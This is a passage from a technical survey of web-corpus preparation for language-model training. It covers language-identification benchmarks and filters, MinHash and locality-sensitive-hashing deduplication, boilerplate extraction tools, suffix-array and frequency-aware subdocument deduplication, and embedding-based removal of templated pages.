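| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD2, Google's predecessor to CLD3 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
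| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID, for African languages | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

All eight language identification tools did worse on web text. CLD2 has the highest score on CommonLID, but it covers fewer languages than GlotLID. If languages a tool doesn't cover count as zero, GlotLID leads by 60.4 to 49.5.

GlotLID's 28-point drop doesn't cleanly measure how much harder web text is, because the two tests cover different languages and CommonLID has very little text in some of them. Thirty-one of its varieties have fewer than 100 lines, and Polish has only one. If a classifier labelled that line correctly but mistook ten of the other 373,229 lines for Polish, its F1 for Polish would be 17. That score would count as much towards the average as the score for Indonesian, which has 33,828 lines.

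Some labels in CommonLID also overlap. It tags some lines "Arabic" and others "Standard Arabic", and the scoring matches labels by their codes, so a classifier can lose points for a reasonable answer. At least one of GlotLID's listed mistakes seems to be an error in the benchmark. GlotLID labelled the line Uyghur, but the benchmark's label is Uzbek. The line is about religious freedom for Uyghurs and appears to be in Uyghur, written in Latin letters.

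The way CommonLID's documents were chosen probably also makes it too easy. Volunteers could not search billions of pages for a rare language, so the team gave them documents that fastText, OpenLID or GlotLID had already assigned to it, along with text from MADLAD-400, whose makers had used a different classifier. Speakers of a language therefore never saw pages that all of these classifiers had missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the benchmark towards languages and styles that existing classifiers recognise, and that it may have skewed the results, since they tested fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID on it. Some volunteers had hardly anything to label because the classifiers had found so few documents in their language.

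Biases in both directions make 68.6 an unreliable estimate of GlotLID's accuracy on the web. The benchmark is better evidence that high scores on clean text do not carry over to web text.

The team also asked four of OpenAI's general-purpose language models to identify languages, using about 15,000 lines from all six test sets.

| Average F1 | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 widely covered languages |
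|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the widely covered languages but was 20 points behind on the full set. The comparison favours GlotLID, because the test data includes Bible translations similar to its training text. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Computation is a more lasting obstacle, as these models need orders of magnitude more of it than GlotLID and a crawl has billions of pages.

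### Confidence thresholds

Discarding pages whose label has low confidence is a simple remedy, but a single cut-off for every language, such as the 0.7 used for mC4, works poorly for languages with close relatives. The confidences for a page add up to 1, so the total is split between such a language and its relatives, and even correct labels may have low confidence.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language:

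threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

The median and standard deviation describe the confidence scores of all pages with that label. If the median is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.13, the threshold is 0.82. The outer part of the formula keeps the result between 0.3 and 0.9. The threshold was 0.82 for French, 0.68 for Hindi, the maximum of 0.9 for Russian and the minimum of 0.3 for Swahili. Even that low threshold removed 64% of the pages labelled Swahili.

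To find the best thresholds, the team trained small language models on text selected at different thresholds in nine languages and compared their scores on standard tasks. For every language except Chinese and Hindi, the formula gives a threshold inside the best range or within 0.002 of it. The team designed the formula after looking at these results, so they support it less strongly than they appear to.

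The scores are also noisy. The Turkish model's score fell from 10.9% to 9.3% when the team removed the least confident 6% of pages, then rose to 11.5% when it removed 10%. The evidence of a benefit is clearer for Swahili, where the score rose from 8.8% without a threshold to 10.9% with a threshold of 0.3.

When a page's language is missing from the classifier's list, the classifier often gives the page a wrong label with high confidence, and no confidence threshold can remove such a page.

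### Lists of distinctive words

Checking whole words can catch errors that come from letter sequences. A classifier may label an English sentence about essays as Oromo even though it contains hardly any Oromo words. Caswell and colleagues tried two such filters on their crawl. One kept a sentence if at least 20% of its words were in a list for the language, and raised median precision from 5.5% to 52.5%. The other required at least one word that was common in the language but rare on the web as a whole, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin, and reached 47.5%.

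A transformer trained on both labelled text and the noisy crawl reached 71.2%. No method was best for every language. For Oromo, the filter based on distinctive words reached 80% and the transformer only 33%, while for Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi, the figures were 4% and 83%. Swiss German stayed at 2% with either word filter and reached at most 16% with the transformer.

FineWeb2's filter for smaller languages also uses lists of distinctive words. Penedo and colleagues divided each word's count in one language's reference text by its count in all languages together, and listed the words that scored above 0.85. For example, a word that occurs 90 times in Bavarian text and 10 times in everything else scores 0.9 and qualifies. The filter keeps a document if it contains at least one word from the list.

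Native speakers checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Correct documents kept | Wrong documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95% | 95% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 98% | 88% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% | 63% |

The filter removed a larger share of the wrong documents for Gilaki than for Bavarian. But nearly three-quarters of the documents left under the Gilaki label were wrong, because only 42 of the original 2,000 were in Gilaki. The team blames the weak result for Moroccan Arabic on reference text that represents the language poorly. Requiring more than one word would raise precision, but someone would have to tune the number for each language, and the filter might discard more good pages.

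### Classifiers from 2026

The new version of OpenLID addresses several faults that readers found in HPLT 3.0. Fedorova and colleagues added Serbian training text in Latin script and a label for text that is not in any language, and they merged some varieties that the old version often confused, such as eight kinds of Arabic.

HPLT 4.0 used only labels on which OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed. Requiring agreement gave the lowest false positive rate on three general test sets, but it loses a lot of text in some languages. In the parliamentary debates, it raised precision for Serbian in Latin script from 95% to 98% and cut recall from 54% to 29%.

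Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) present UniLID in *What Language is This?*. Unlike fastText, UniLID stores a separate table for each language with the probability of every word fragment. To label a text, it uses each table to find the most probable way to split the text into fragments, multiplies those fragments' probabilities and chooses the language with the highest result. Because the tables are independent, developers can add a language without retraining the others.

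The best version of UniLID trained on text from the GlotLID project had an F1 of 94.9 on held-out text in 1,940 languages, compared with 93.3 for a fastText classifier trained on the same data. Its false positive rate was 0.0018%, compared with 0.0027% for fastText. If recall stayed at 95%, these rates would give a precision of about 15% for UniLID and 10% for fastText in the earlier example of 10,000 pages among 3 billion.

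On FLORES+'s predecessor, however, UniLID scored lower than GlotLID (93.2 against 96.8). UniLID's clearest strength is that it needs little training text. In a test with 235 languages, a basic version trained on five samples of each was right 69% of the time, compared with about 10% for fastText. This could help with languages that have a few pages of ordinary writing besides the Bible.

Small specialised classifiers are another option. Most general classifiers either have no label for Romansh, a language of Switzerland, or treat it as a single variety. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes six varieties with an average accuracy of 97%. That figure is for text similar to the classifier's training data, so accuracy on ordinary web pages could be considerably lower.

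## Finding mirror sites and near-identical pages

In the 1990s, researchers looked for copied websites, or mirrors, to improve search engines. A search engine that recognises mirrors can avoid storing the same pages twice and can send users to the copy when the original is down. Mirrors also distort link-based rankings, because every copy repeats the original's links.

### Comparing whole sites

The method that takes the least computation compares only web addresses. Each address names a host, such as a university's web server. If two hosts both have pages whose addresses end in "manual/chapter3/figures.html", and hundreds of other endings match too, one host is probably a mirror of the other. In 1999, Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder searched 180 million addresses for patterns like this and found about 30,000 pairs of possible mirrors. They then downloaded around 20 pages from each candidate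 and checked whether the corresponding pages were nearly identical.

Bharat, Broder and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of techniques to find mirrored hosts on the WWW*, tested ways to find mirrors without using page content. The methods used 140 million URLs on 230,000 hosts, the hosts' IP addresses and the links between pages. The best method combined five algorithms to rank pairs of hosts. Across 100,000 ranked pairs, it had a recall of 86% and a precision of 57%, so 43% of the pairs it reported were not mirrors. That is good enough for a list of candidates to check, but a developer who deleted one host from every pair would lose many unrelated sites.

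Training pipelines mostly compare individual pages rather than look for mirror sites, and even perfect mirror detection would not be a good substitute. Suppose a site has 100,000 pages, a mirror copies all of them, and the crawler takes 10,000 at random from each. About 1,000 pages will be in the crawl twice. Comparing pages removes one copy of each, while dropping the mirror would also remove about 9,000 pages that appear nowhere else in the crawl. Page comparison can also find reprints on sites that are not mirrors, repeat captures of the same page, and mirrors that have changed all the addresses.

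### Identical text

Exact hashing is usually the first step. It takes little compute because the program reads each document only once, then sorts the hashes to put identical ones next to each other. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection started with 245 billion web pages when it prepared the training data for Beam, its open-weight language model. After it extracted the text and removed exact copies, 97 billion documents remained.

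In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues removed formatting from each page and converted the text to lowercase before hashing it, so copies that differ only in layout get the same hash. Copies with different headers still get different hashes, so finding them requires measuring how much text they share.

### Measuring how much two pages share

The usual measure starts by cutting each page into overlapping sequences of words, called word n-grams or shingles. Broder and colleagues give the example "a rose is a rose is a rose", which contains five four-word sequences but only three different ones, each counted once. FineWeb and FineWeb2 both use five-word sequences, so a page of 1,000 words has up to 996 different ones.

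The Jaccard similarity of pages A and B is the number of sequences found in both, divided by the number found in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 if the pages have exactly the same sequences and 0 if they have none in common.

Small edits can lower the score considerably, because changing one word affects up to five sequences. Suppose an article has 1,000 different sequences, and a copy has 20 evenly spaced words replaced. Each version has 100 sequences that the other lacks, so the similarity is 900 / 1,100, or 0.82. With 50 replacements, the similarity is 750 / 1,250, or 0.6, even though 95% of the words are unchanged.

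### MinHash signatures

Computing this for every pair of pages is impossible on the scale of the web. Broder and colleagues had 30 million pages, and comparing each with every other would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons. MinHash, which grew out of their work, first reduces each page to a short signature. With the settings in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it works like this:

1. A hash function turns each five-word sequence on the page into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest.
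2. It does the same with 111 other hash functions.
3. The 112 numbers it has kept are the page's signature.

For any one hash function, the probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the share of all their sequences that are on both pages. This is because the hash function in effect puts these sequences into a random order, so each is equally likely to come first, and the smallest numbers match only if the first sequence is on both pages.

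One could estimate the similarity of two pages by counting how many of their 112 numbers match. If the true similarity is 0.75, the estimate will usually be within 0.08 of it. But there are still far too many pairs to compare them all this way.

### Grouping pages that may match

Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by sorting pages into groups so that similar pages are likely to fall in the same group. FineWeb divides the 112 numbers into 14 buckets of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. The program can sort the pages by the numbers in each bucket in turn and look only at pages whose numbers match.

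If two pages have similarity s, the chance of catching them follows in four steps:

- One number matches with probability s.
- All eight numbers in a bucket match with probability s^8.
- None of the 14 buckets matches with probability (1 − s^8)^14.
- At least one bucket matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

For example, two pages with a similarity of 0.8 have a 17% chance of matching in any one bucket, so with 14 buckets the pair has a 92% chance of being detected.

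Penedo and colleagues used the same settings for FineWeb2. The table compares these settings with two others. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) used eight buckets of eight for a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. RefinedWeb, an earlier English web corpus, used 450 buckets of 20. Most of the table's figures are calculated from the formula.

| Similarity | FineWeb and FineWeb2 | Wieszcz-XIX | RefinedWeb |
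|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 57% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 77% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An ideal method would match every pair of pages above a chosen similarity and none below it. RefinedWeb comes closest, but it needs 9,000 hashes per page. At eight bytes per hash, a RefinedWeb signature would take 72,000 bytes and a FineWeb signature about 900, while the average document in FineWeb2 has only about 4,000 bytes of text. The FineWeb team accepted less certainty about pages near the threshold to save computing and storage.

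### A mirrored article

Suppose an article of 1,000 words appears on its original site with a 20-word header and 80 words of comments. A mirror carries the same article with a different 30-word header and 150 words of comments from its own readers. The extraction program keeps everything, and the two pages share only the article.

The original page has 1,100 words and therefore 1,096 five-word sequences. The mirror has 1,180 words and 1,176 sequences. The pages share the 996 sequences that lie entirely within the article, so together they contain 1,096 + 1,176 − 996 = 1,276 distinct sequences. Their similarity is 996 / 1,276, or 0.78, and FineWeb's settings would catch the pair 87% of the time.

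The result depends heavily on the text around the article:

| Change to the example | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 87% |
| Extraction removes both headers and all comments | 1 | 100% |
| The mirror has 600 words of comments | 0.58 | 16% |
| The article has only 300 words | 0.51 | 7% |

In every row, the article itself is an exact copy, so improving extraction can help find mirrors more than improving the matching method. Short articles benefit most because a header and a few comments make up a larger share of the page.

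### Copies that fall below the threshold

Many real copies have a similarity well under 0.75. The article with 50 replaced words has a 21% chance of a match under FineWeb's settings. For the Armenian reprints discussed earlier, the developers aimed for a threshold of about 0.72. Two pages with that similarity would have a 65% chance of a match under FineWeb's settings.

Differences in spelling can hide a copy almost completely. Kocur's corpus contains carefully transcribed books in modernised spelling and scans in the original spelling, which software has converted to text with some errors. Two editions of the same work can therefore share very few five-word sequences. Using MinHash, Kocur removed only 418 of 298,102 documents, mostly repeated uploads of the same scan and newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued more than once. Kocur describes this as a lower bound on the duplication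 in the corpus.

A short article inside a long page is also hard to find. If a page contains all of a 300-word article and 2,700 words of other text, the similarity is 296 / 2,996, or about 0.1, and a match is practically impossible. When one page contains the whole of another, their similarity equals the number of sequences on the shorter page divided by the number on the longer. If the longer page has just a third more sequences, the similarity is 0.75.

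Broder and colleagues defined a second measure for this case, called containment:

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The short article's containment is 1 however long the other page is. But the buckets are poorly suited to finding pages by containment. The extra text on the longer page supplies many of its smallest hash numbers, so the two signatures differ. Broder and colleagues proposed estimating containment from samples that grow with the length of the page. Limiting each sample to an average of between 50 and 100 sequences saves space, but makes the estimates unreliable when a very short document is inside a much longer one.

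After deduplication, Kocur sampled 2,944 documents for testing his models and compared them with the training data to see how much duplication remained. In 180 of them (6%), at least half of the text also appeared in the training data.

### Chains of matches

Once the program has found matching pairs, it joins them into duplicate clusters. If page A matches page C, and page C matches page B, all three go into the same cluster even if A and B do not match. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster and deletes the rest.

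Broder and colleagues point out that successive versions of a paper may be almost the same while version 100 is very different from version 1. They also note that the distance between two pages, defined as 1 − J, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. If each page in a chain has a similarity of 0.75 to the next, the distance between them is 0.25. The pages at the ends of the chain then have a similarity of at least 0.5 after two links and at least 0.25 after three, but there is no guaranteed minimum after four or more.

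Chance matches can make chains longer. At a similarity of 0.5, FineWeb's settings match one pair in 19, so a page that is this similar to 1,000 other pages will match about 53 of them on average. Such matches are most likely on large sites that fill the same template with different text. The cluster can then include pages that a reader would consider different, and the program will delete all but one page in the cluster.

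Broder and colleagues reduced false matches between pages by ignoring any sequence found in more than 1,000 documents. Software had generated nearly all of these sequences, and some made unrelated pages look similar. Ignoring them also left fewer pairs to process, since 1,000 documents that share a sequence form almost 500,000 pairs.

### Languages written without spaces

A five-word sequence is easy to find in English, where spaces and punctuation separate the words. Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Chinese and Japanese do not put a space after every word. If a program splits Thai text at its spaces, a "word" may be an entire sentence.

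Suppose a Thai page has 20 such sentences, and therefore only 16 five-"word" sequences. Correcting one typo in the middle changes five of them, which lowers the similarity between the two versions to 11 / 21, or 0.52, and the chance of a match to 8%. If the program instead divides the same page into 300 real words, the similarity is about 0.97 and a match is almost certain. Treating every character as a word would make unrelated pages look too similar, because they share many five-character sequences.

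Penedo and colleagues collected programs that separate words in particular languages, including Thai, Khmer, Lao, Tibetan and Burmese. Most of the languages in FineWeb2 have no such program, so the team used a language family tree to choose one made for a related language. Neapolitan and Sicilian, for example, use the Italian one. For scripts that still had no match, they used the program for the best-resourced language written in that script.

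A borrowed program for splitting text will make mistakes, but these may matter less for deduplication than for other steps. Deduplication mainly needs two copies of a passage to be split in the same way, even if the splits are wrong.

### Copies with different language labels

Deduplicating each language separately, as Penedo and colleagues did, greatly reduces the number of documents to compare and lets each language have its own way of separating words. But the program then never compares a mislabelled copy with the correctly labelled ones.

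A language classifier gives exact copies the same label, but it may give near-duplicates different ones. For example, a mirror may add a menu in another language, or a few comments may change an article's label from Croatian to Bosnian.

Deduplication can then increase the proportion of copies with the wrong label. Suppose a crawl has 40 near-identical copies of a Croatian article, and the classifier labels 38 of them Croatian and two Bosnian. Before deduplication, 5% of the copies are mislabelled. If the program deduplicates each language separately and finds every match, one copy labelled Croatian and one labelled Bosnian remain, so half are mislabelled. One page more or less hardly matters to the Croatian corpus, but the Bosnian corpus is smaller, so it has less genuine text to outweigh the mislabelled page.

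One remedy is to also compare documents across languages, but the program must then split every document into words in the same way, whatever its language label. Reflection removed duplicates both within individual sources and across Beam's entire training mixture.

### Checking each match

In FineWeb's method, a match in one bucket is enough to delete a page. Reflection treats MinHash matches only as candidates and checks them by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It counts these edits in tokens and adjusts the total for length. If two documents are similar enough, it deletes the one ranked lower based on source and quality.

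In the mirrored article example, if each token is a word, turning one page into the other takes 180 edits (30 for the header and 150 for the comments), or 15% of the longer page's 1,180 words. Edit distance also depends on order. Two pages that list the same 200 product descriptions in different orders have almost the same five-word sequences, but turning one list into the other would take many edits.

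The check can reject false matches, but it cannot recover copies that MinHash missed. For example, the article with 50 replaced words has an edit distance of only 5% of its length, so the check would very likely confirm it as a copy. But with FineWeb's MinHash settings, the article would reach the check only about one time in five.

Checking each pair should also reduce the damage from chains, since the program deletes a page only if it resembles a particular higher-ranked page. But if that higher-ranked page is itself deleted as a copy of a third page, the corpus may still be left with nothing that closely resembles the first.

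For some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, Reflection deletes the lower-ranked documents without a full check, because checking every match would be slow. The standard way to compute edit distance uses a table with one cell for every pair of tokens, so comparing two documents of 1,000 tokens takes a million cells, and comparing two of 100,000 takes ten billion. A cluster of 100,000 pages also contains about five billion pairs. Skipping some checks saves time and finds more of the real copies, but it also lets through some false matches.

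After exact deduplication, Reflection divided the web pages by subject and language and removed near-duplicates within each group. This cut the English text by 53%, from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. The code, science and mathematics groups, which Reflection had separated from the general English pages, shrank by 52%, 42% and 36%. These figures include false matches as well as true copies, so they measure how much text the step removed but not how accurate it was.

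## Finding templates and boilerplate repeated across different pages

Deduplicating whole pages does not remove text that is repeated on otherwise different pages. Suppose two 1,000-word news articles end with the same 60-word subscription notice. They share 56 of their 1,936 distinct five-word sequences, a similarity of only 0.03. A threshold low enough to catch the notice would delete the articles too. Pomikalek (2011), in *Removing Boilerplate and Duplicate Content from Web Corpora*, points out that search engines do not count such partly matching pages as near-duplicates, but that any repeated text is a problem in a text corpus.

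Templated pages from listing and aggregator sites can also have low similarity. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from C4. Two pages advertise flights in the same text of about 45 words, except for the countries, airports, starting months and number of weekly flights. Because of these changes, the pages share only 19 of 64 five-word sequences, a similarity of 0.30. FineWeb's settings would match them less than 0.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues did find the pair with MinHash, probably because other pages from the site differ in fewer values and link the two in a chain.

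### Extracting the main text

Extraction programs can remove a notice before anyone compares pages. jusText, which Pomikalek wrote, works in four steps:

1. It splits the page wherever the HTML starts a new block, such as a paragraph, heading or list item.
2. It rejects blocks in which much of the text is links, and short blocks with any link at all.
3. It keeps long blocks that contain enough function words, such as "the" and "of", because these are common in sentences and rare in lists.
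4. It judges the remaining blocks by their neighbours, since main text and boilerplate each tend to occur in clusters.

Trafilatura also uses rules, but is designed to keep lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse is fast because it uses simpler rules based on HTML tags and text patterns. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) notes that FineWeb used Trafilatura, DCLM used Resiliparse and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC used jusText.

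A privacy notice written in full sentences with no links looks like main text by all of jusText's cues. So does a summary of another article, if its link is in a separate block. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of several page types, lists snippets from each page that an extraction program should keep and others that it should remove. Resiliparse kept 74.5% of the wanted snippets but also 22.8% of the unwanted ones, two to three times as many as other leading programs. Trafilatura kept 69.5% of the wanted snippets. Goose3 kept only 2.4% of the unwanted snippets but missed half of the wanted ones.

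Language models can extract text better than rule-based programs, though the size of the advantage depends on the test. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor called MinerU-HTML. On the project's own benchmark, which measures overlap with a reference text, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Trafilatura and 0.62 for Resiliparse. Forums and question-and-answer pages were among the hardest for the rule-based programs. On WCXB, which uses a different measure, MinerU-HTML's lead was much smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79 for Trafilatura and 0.80 for Resiliparse.

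All these programs process one page at a time, so they cannot detect that a block recurs across a site. Pomikalek describes older methods that compare pages from the same site. One hashes every part of each page's HTML structure and marks the parts that recur on many of the site's pages. It misses advertisements that change from page to page, and it needs enough pages from each site, which a crawl often lacks. *PACE* (2026) takes a related approach for articles, training a separate extractor for each publisher.

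Strict extraction also loses useful text. jusText generally drops tables because they contain few full sentences. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which one-fifth of the text came from pages with tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9% when those pages were extracted with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText.

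The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive later steps. The same team applied identical filters and deduplication to the output of all three programs, and 61% of the pages that remained came from only one program's output. Combining the three sets gave up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, but it also brought back some near-duplicates, because deduplication may keep one copy of a page in one program's output and a different copy in another's. A further round of deduplication on the combined set removed 7–8% of the tokens.

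### Extraction in other languages

A list of function words works for only one language. In *Out-of-the-Box and Into the Ditch*, Barbaresi and Lejeune (2020) ran several extractors on 1,694 pages in five languages and counted how often the output was less than a tenth as long as the correct text. The table gives their results for jusText.

| Language of the page | Nearly empty, English setting | Nearly empty, matching setting |
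|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Greek | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Polish | 99.6% | 0% |
| Russian | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Chinese | 29.2% | 28.7% |

Setting jusText to the page's language solves the problem for Greek, Polish and Russian, but pipelines usually identify the language only after extraction. A developer who wants to use jusText therefore has to guess the language from the raw page or use the language-independent mode, which works without function words. According to the release notes on PyPI's *jusText* page, it counts characters instead of words where possible, to cope with languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Thai.

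The test pages date from 2011 and 2012, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's web. But jusText still depends on a word list. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) warns that jusText can exclude non-English paragraphs by default.

Newer benchmarks do not fill the gap, since WCXB consists mainly of English pages. The makers of multilingual corpora have had to choose settings with little evidence. When its main method fails on a page, Trafilatura can switch to a simpler one that leaves most boilerplate in place. For HPLT's second release, Burchell and colleagues turned this fallback off, preferring to lose some documents. Oepen and colleagues still list boilerplate removal among the limitations of version 3.0, and say such problems are often worse in languages with less text.

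### Searching for repeated passages

Whatever boilerplate survives extraction, a developer can look for the same words elsewhere in the corpus. Lee and colleagues do this with a suffix array. The program joins all the documents into one long sequence and considers the text from every possible starting point to the end. It then sorts these endings alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is:

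a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Sorting puts endings that begin with the same letters next to each other, so "ana" and "anana" show that "ana" occurs twice. In a corpus, the program goes down the sorted list and marks any neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. No one has to specify beforehand where a notice begins or ends.

In C4, 7.18% of the tokens were in such repeats, even though C4's makers had already used hashing to remove repeated paragraphs. One 61-word sentence of generic praise for wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. Hashing paragraphs misses a repeated sentence like this if the rest of the paragraph varies.

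The suffix array also misses some repeated text. The two flight pages never share more than 13 words in a row, so a 50-token search finds nothing. It misses short notices too, including the ten-word line from blog software that is so common in C4. Lee and colleagues also warn that text crediting a source often repeats across documents, so the program may delete the credit and keep the content.

Suffix arrays are also large, at 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers therefore usually divide the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, so they miss matches between shards.

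Hashing lines or paragraphs scales more easily, because many machines can share the work and still count every copy in the corpus. The whole line or paragraph must match, so the method misses a repeated sentence inside an otherwise unique paragraph unless it also splits the text into sentences.

### How many copies to keep

In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent measured how much repetition remains after page-level deduplication. They removed near-duplicate pages from a web corpus with MinHash, split the remaining pages into lines or sentences, and counted how often each one occurred. Before counting, they replaced numbers with placeholders so that lines differing only in a date or price would count as the same. The figures for 5–20 occurrences are calculated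 from the others.

| Occurrences in the corpus | Share of text, split into lines | Share of text, split into sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2–4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5–20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The team then read examples from each frequency range. The most frequent repeats were mainly templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs, legitimate quotations and passages from different versions of a text. Wang and colleagues give no error rates for this reading, but their findings suggest that a program should treat a line with three copies differently from one with three thousand.

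Searching in shards already has this effect to some extent. Suppose a passage has C copies, a program assigns each at random to one of N shards, and it deletes every copy in any shard that holds two or more. A given copy survives only if none of the other C − 1 copies is in its shard. Each of those copies is in a different shard with probability 1 − 1/N, so the expected fraction that survives is:

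(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With ten shards and two copies of a passage, the expected fraction of copies that survive is 0.9, or 1.8 copies on average. With 50 copies, the fraction is 0.9^49, or about 0.57%. That is an average of 0.29 copies, so the passage usually disappears completely.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the program deletes all matching copies in a shard. Lee and colleagues describe removing a passage from only one of two matching documents. If each shard kept one copy, about ten of the 50 would remain.

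Wang and colleagues use the formula as a guide to how many copies to keep, not as a description of real shards. Their program counts copies across the whole corpus, and N is simply a setting that controls how strict the rule is. They chose N = 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, the final rule is:

g = C × 0.97^(C − 1)

copies to keep = 1 + (g − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up

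The second part of the rule keeps fewer copies of longer passages, which are more likely to be templates or direct copies than phrases that people wrote independently. The rule keeps one copy of a passage with 512 characters or more.

| Copies in the corpus | Kept, 100 characters long | Kept, 400 characters long | Kept, 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
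| 50 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Finally, to avoid leaving many small gaps in a document, the program deletes surplus text only in runs of at least 100 characters. A 60-character copyright line between two unique paragraphs therefore stays, however often it recurs.

To test the rule, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each of several versions of FineWeb-Edu. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

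| Deduplication | Tokens left (trillions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original corpus | 6.28 | 51.89 |
| MinHash only | 1.01 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 0.94 | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 0.91 | 52.90 |
| The new rule only | not given | 52.92 |

After MinHash, the new rule beat suffix arrays by only 0.11 points. When Li, Gardner and colleagues repeated training runs of a much smaller model, the average score on their own benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point. Larger models may vary less, but a gap of 0.11 is still too small to justify preferring either method. The new rule's 0.76-point lead over keeping one copy is more informative, because both methods found the same repeats and differed only in how many they kept. It also fits an earlier result from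 FineWeb, where several ways of keeping one copy of each line all did worse than MinHash applied within each snapshot.

On web pages containing code, the new rule removed about 11% of the tokens and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. This gain is much larger, but the team compared the rule only with doing no further deduplication, so suffix arrays might have achieved the same.

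### Comparing documents by meaning

Even Tencent's method misses the flight pages, because replacing numbers with placeholders hides the different weekly totals but not the different countries and airports. Embeddings can find such pages because a few changed names have little effect on a page's meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

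Li and colleagues, who made CuraWeb, used embeddings to cluster the documents left after MinHash deduplication. They found tax and salary calculators, as well as colour-code reference pages that shared a template. In the worst templated clusters, up to 99.96% of the documents were duplicates.

The CuraWeb team gives two reasons not to delete a document whenever its similarity to another exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. First, the same score can mean different things with different embedding models. One model they tested gave high scores to documents that merely began alike, and more than 40% of its high-scoring matches were wrong. Second, technical documents share so much vocabulary that they can score highly without being copies.

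The team chose the best of four embedding models and used GPT-4o to judge whether pairs were real duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not.

The program works through each cluster in batches, comparing documents with those it has already kept. Each match gives a document points based on how similar the two are. The program removes a document once it has at least 10 points, which takes several matches.

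| Similarity | Points | Wrong matches, single pairs | Wrong matches, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.03% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.89% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.13% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.70% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.49% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.45% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.37% |

Suppose a salary calculator for Ohio has a similarity of 0.985 to the one for Texas and 0.93 to the one for Maine. The Ohio page gets 7 + 3 = 10 points, so the program removes it. Voting works much better for large templated clusters than for isolated pairs, because a single match is worth at most 8 points and two copies with no other similar pages can never reach 10. The program can still separate such a pair if both pages are in the same batch, where a strict cut-off applies.

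Voting reduced the errors in every band, but more than a quarter of the matches in the highest band were still wrong. These rates also depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a duplicate, such as whether a calculator for Ohio duplicates one for Texas. If the lowest error rate in the table applied to all 1.55 billion documents that this step removed, about 340 million of them would not have been duplicates.

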